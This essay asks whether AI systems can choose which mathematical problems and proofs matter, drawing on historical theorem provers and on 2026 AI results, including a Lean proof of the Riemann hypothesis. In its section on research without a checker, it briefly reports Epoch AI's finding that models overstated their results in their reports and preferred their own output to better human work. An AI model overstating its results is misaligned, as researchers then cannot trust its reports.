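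Even when a question is decidable, someone has to judge whether it is worth the trouble. In a 1939 paper that Blum discusses, Turing divided mathematical reasoning into intuition, by which we see that a statement is true without a chain of reasoning, and ingenuity, by which we arrange statements into a proof. If a program lists every possible proof in order, he wrote, patience can replace ingenuity. But he said in a footnote that he was leaving out "that most important faculty which distinguishes topics of interest from others".

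### From the Logic Theorist to Riemann

The first well-known program to prove theorems was the Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw completed in 1956. It worked backwards from the theorem to be proved, looking for an axiom or earlier theorem from which it would follow. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell. One of its proofs was neater than theirs, and its makers submitted an article naming the program as an author, but a logic journal declined it. Whitehead and Russell had picked the theorems and axioms, and the programmers the rules of thumb that guided the search, but the program picked the steps and so found proofs that nobody had given it.

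In 2026 machines did the same for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10 × 10 grid of 100 points, for example, has 180 such pairs. He conjectured that for any exponent above 1, however close to 1, the largest possible count is below n raised to that exponent once n is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this, and nine mathematicians outside the company verified the argument, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

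OpenAI's models went on to prove the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI says in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that the models found the proof on 18 October. By the next day there was a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the company published both versions a week later. The result implies two other famous conjectures in every dimension. Mathematicians had already worked out those connections, so the models didn't need to discover that the problem mattered.

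The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, states that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single vertical line. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Anthropic, Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of its model Claude in the summer of 2026 to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed, and Sumner told it to try again. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, while he sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

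Claude combined earlier mathematicians' results to show that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6%, but it didn't prove the hypothesis. It searched 54 papers to check that the result was new, and offered to write it up. Nobody had asked for this theorem, so Claude did more than prove a statement it was given. But mathematicians had been raising the percentage for decades, and anyone familiar with the subject would have known that a large increase was worth publishing. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week before.

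Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The problem had fascinated him all his life, so the person who chose it cared about it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* contrasts this with the results OpenAI had released on 6 October, almost all of which came from a simple prompt. Quanta counts 377 results, while Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, counts 706. So the models chose nearly all of the method in the October results, whereas Alpöge and Claude shared that work.

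### The first proof and the right one

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean and no paper. Independent mathematicians used several proof checkers to confirm the next day that every step was valid. Alpöge had written that a readable version came to more than 250,000 pages, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this was a joke and that the true figure was about 60,000. Alpöge added that most of it was probably unnecessary.

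The proof that Claude and Alpöge found was the one that passed, and neither of them picked it as the best of several. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who has argued that his profession should give less credit for being first and more for giving a theorem "its right proof rather than its first proof". McBurnett also quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard, who said of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

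De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, conclude that the code isn't a proof, because people must be able to share a proof and learn from it. The hypothesis is still true, and no longer in doubt, whatever one calls the code. They are right that mathematicians want more than to know whether a statement is true, but an unreadable proof can become readable later. One of OpenAI's October results was a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since unpacked it.

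A machine could also help pick the right proof, for example by writing ten and keeping the shortest. But length is a poor guide to what Buzzard finds missing. The drawing of nested squares explains the theorem about odd numbers better than the algebra does, and it isn't obvious how to measure the length of a drawing.

### Research without a checker

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of AI, wrote after the Riemann proof that the same methods should make AI good at anything one can definitely test (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Ashby's arithmetic suggests the same, since a reliable test that is easy to run supplies as many bits as a machine has time to collect. It also suggests that machines will do worse where tests are hard to run or don't exist.

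The research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a better way of training AI systems. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it compared their attempts with a recent human method that two of the models had never seen. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' reports overstated their results. Researchers can measure how well a training method works, but each measurement takes a training run, whereas a proof checker can reject a bad step almost at once.

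Only an informed reader can judge other parts of research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. That last result matters most here, because a model must recognise better work to improve by making many attempts and keeping the best.

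Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions on which the human authors had not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those authors rejected both results. Two questions are a small sample, and people who have already answered a question their own way may be hard to please. Still, the agents failed at the same kind of task as Epoch's models did.

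### Interesting, according to whom?

Programs have proposed their own theorems since the 1970s. Douglas Lenat's AM, described in 1976, began with about a hundred simple concepts, such as sets, and combined them into new ones. It used rules of thumb Lenat had written to score how interesting the results were. It rediscovered the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lenat later attributed much of its success to the programming language he used, in which small changes to a definition often produced meaningful mathematics.

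Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti, from the 1980s, proposed conjectures about networks of points and links. It came to use a test of whether a conjecture was interesting, which kept the conjecture only if no known network contradicted it and it gave a tighter limit than every existing conjecture for at least one network. Suppose the existing conjectures limit some quantity to at most 5 in one network and 7 in another. A new conjecture that gives limits of 6 and 6 passes because of the second network, while one that gives 6 and 8 doesn't. Graffiti proposed that the average distance between two points in a connected network is never more than the largest number of points that have no direct links among them. The mathematician Fan Chung proved this in 1988.

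Graffiti did pick a theorem worth proving, since mathematicians thought it worth their time. But Fajtlowicz had supplied its standard, which favored tighter limits, and the program had no way to evaluate that standard.

Henri Poincaré described human invention in similar terms in 1908. He thought the mind combines ideas unconsciously and mostly lets through those that appeal to the mathematician's sense of beauty. He compared the conscious inventor to an examiner who sees only candidates who have passed an earlier exam. In Ashby's terms, taste supplies the first 10 bits and checking supplies the rest.

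In 1940, G. H. Hardy tried to say what mathematicians' taste is for. He pointed out that 8,712 and 9,801 are the only four-digit numbers that are whole multiples of their reversals, since 8,712 = 4 × 2,178 and 9,801 = 9 × 1,089. A computer can confirm this instantly. Hardy thought the fact had nothing to interest a mathematician because it leads to no further mathematics, whereas a serious theorem connects significant ideas. In a March 2026 interview that Williams quotes, Tao similarly said that mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were sure a proof would need a new kind of mathematics or a new link between distant fields.

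By that standard, the value of Alpöge and Claude's proof depends on what people find in it. Quanta Magazine quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who was delighted that the proof seemed to contain all the number theory of the past 50 years. If so, the new links may be somewhere in its 17 million lines, but someone still has to find them. A model could help, but Epoch's findings suggest that models are still bad at picking out what matters.

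### Choosing a proof and choosing a problem

Machines now pick steps and find proofs as well as the best mathematicians, and sometimes better. They also pick theorems to aim at, as Claude did in August, though usually within a problem that someone has given them and by standards that mathematicians already share. They rarely pick axioms. Lean proofs normally rest on three axioms that people selected. If a model could add any axiom, it could add the theorem itself and prove it in one line, so people who check machine proofs also check that they add no new axioms. Gödel suggested in 1947 that mathematicians could judge an axiom by how fruitful its consequences are. A machine could apply that test too, but it would need a standard for fruitfulness, which so far has come from its makers and the mathematicians whose work it learned from.

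A machine can select without choosing. A garden sieve, one of Ashby's examples, selects stones from soil, and nobody thinks it chooses them. A program that compares possible steps and takes the one it rates highest does more than a sieve, and it meets McCarthy's conditions for a simple kind of free will. An incompatibilist would deny that this is free choice, but would have to say the same of a human mathematician if her brain is deterministic.

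People also get many of their goals from others, so the fact that someone else set the problem isn't a good objection either. When Sumner left the mathematics to Claude in August, Claude chose its method, much as a doctoral student does when her supervisor has given her a topic.

But the student can also find her topic dull and drop it for another, even if her supervisor objects. That is a choice about what matters, and finding proofs gives little evidence that a machine can make it. Researchers could look for such a choice by giving a model computing time but no problem and seeing what it works on. They could then offer it easier or more famous problems and see whether it keeps returning to its own. The August run couldn't show this, because Sumner supplied both the problem and the encouragement to continue.
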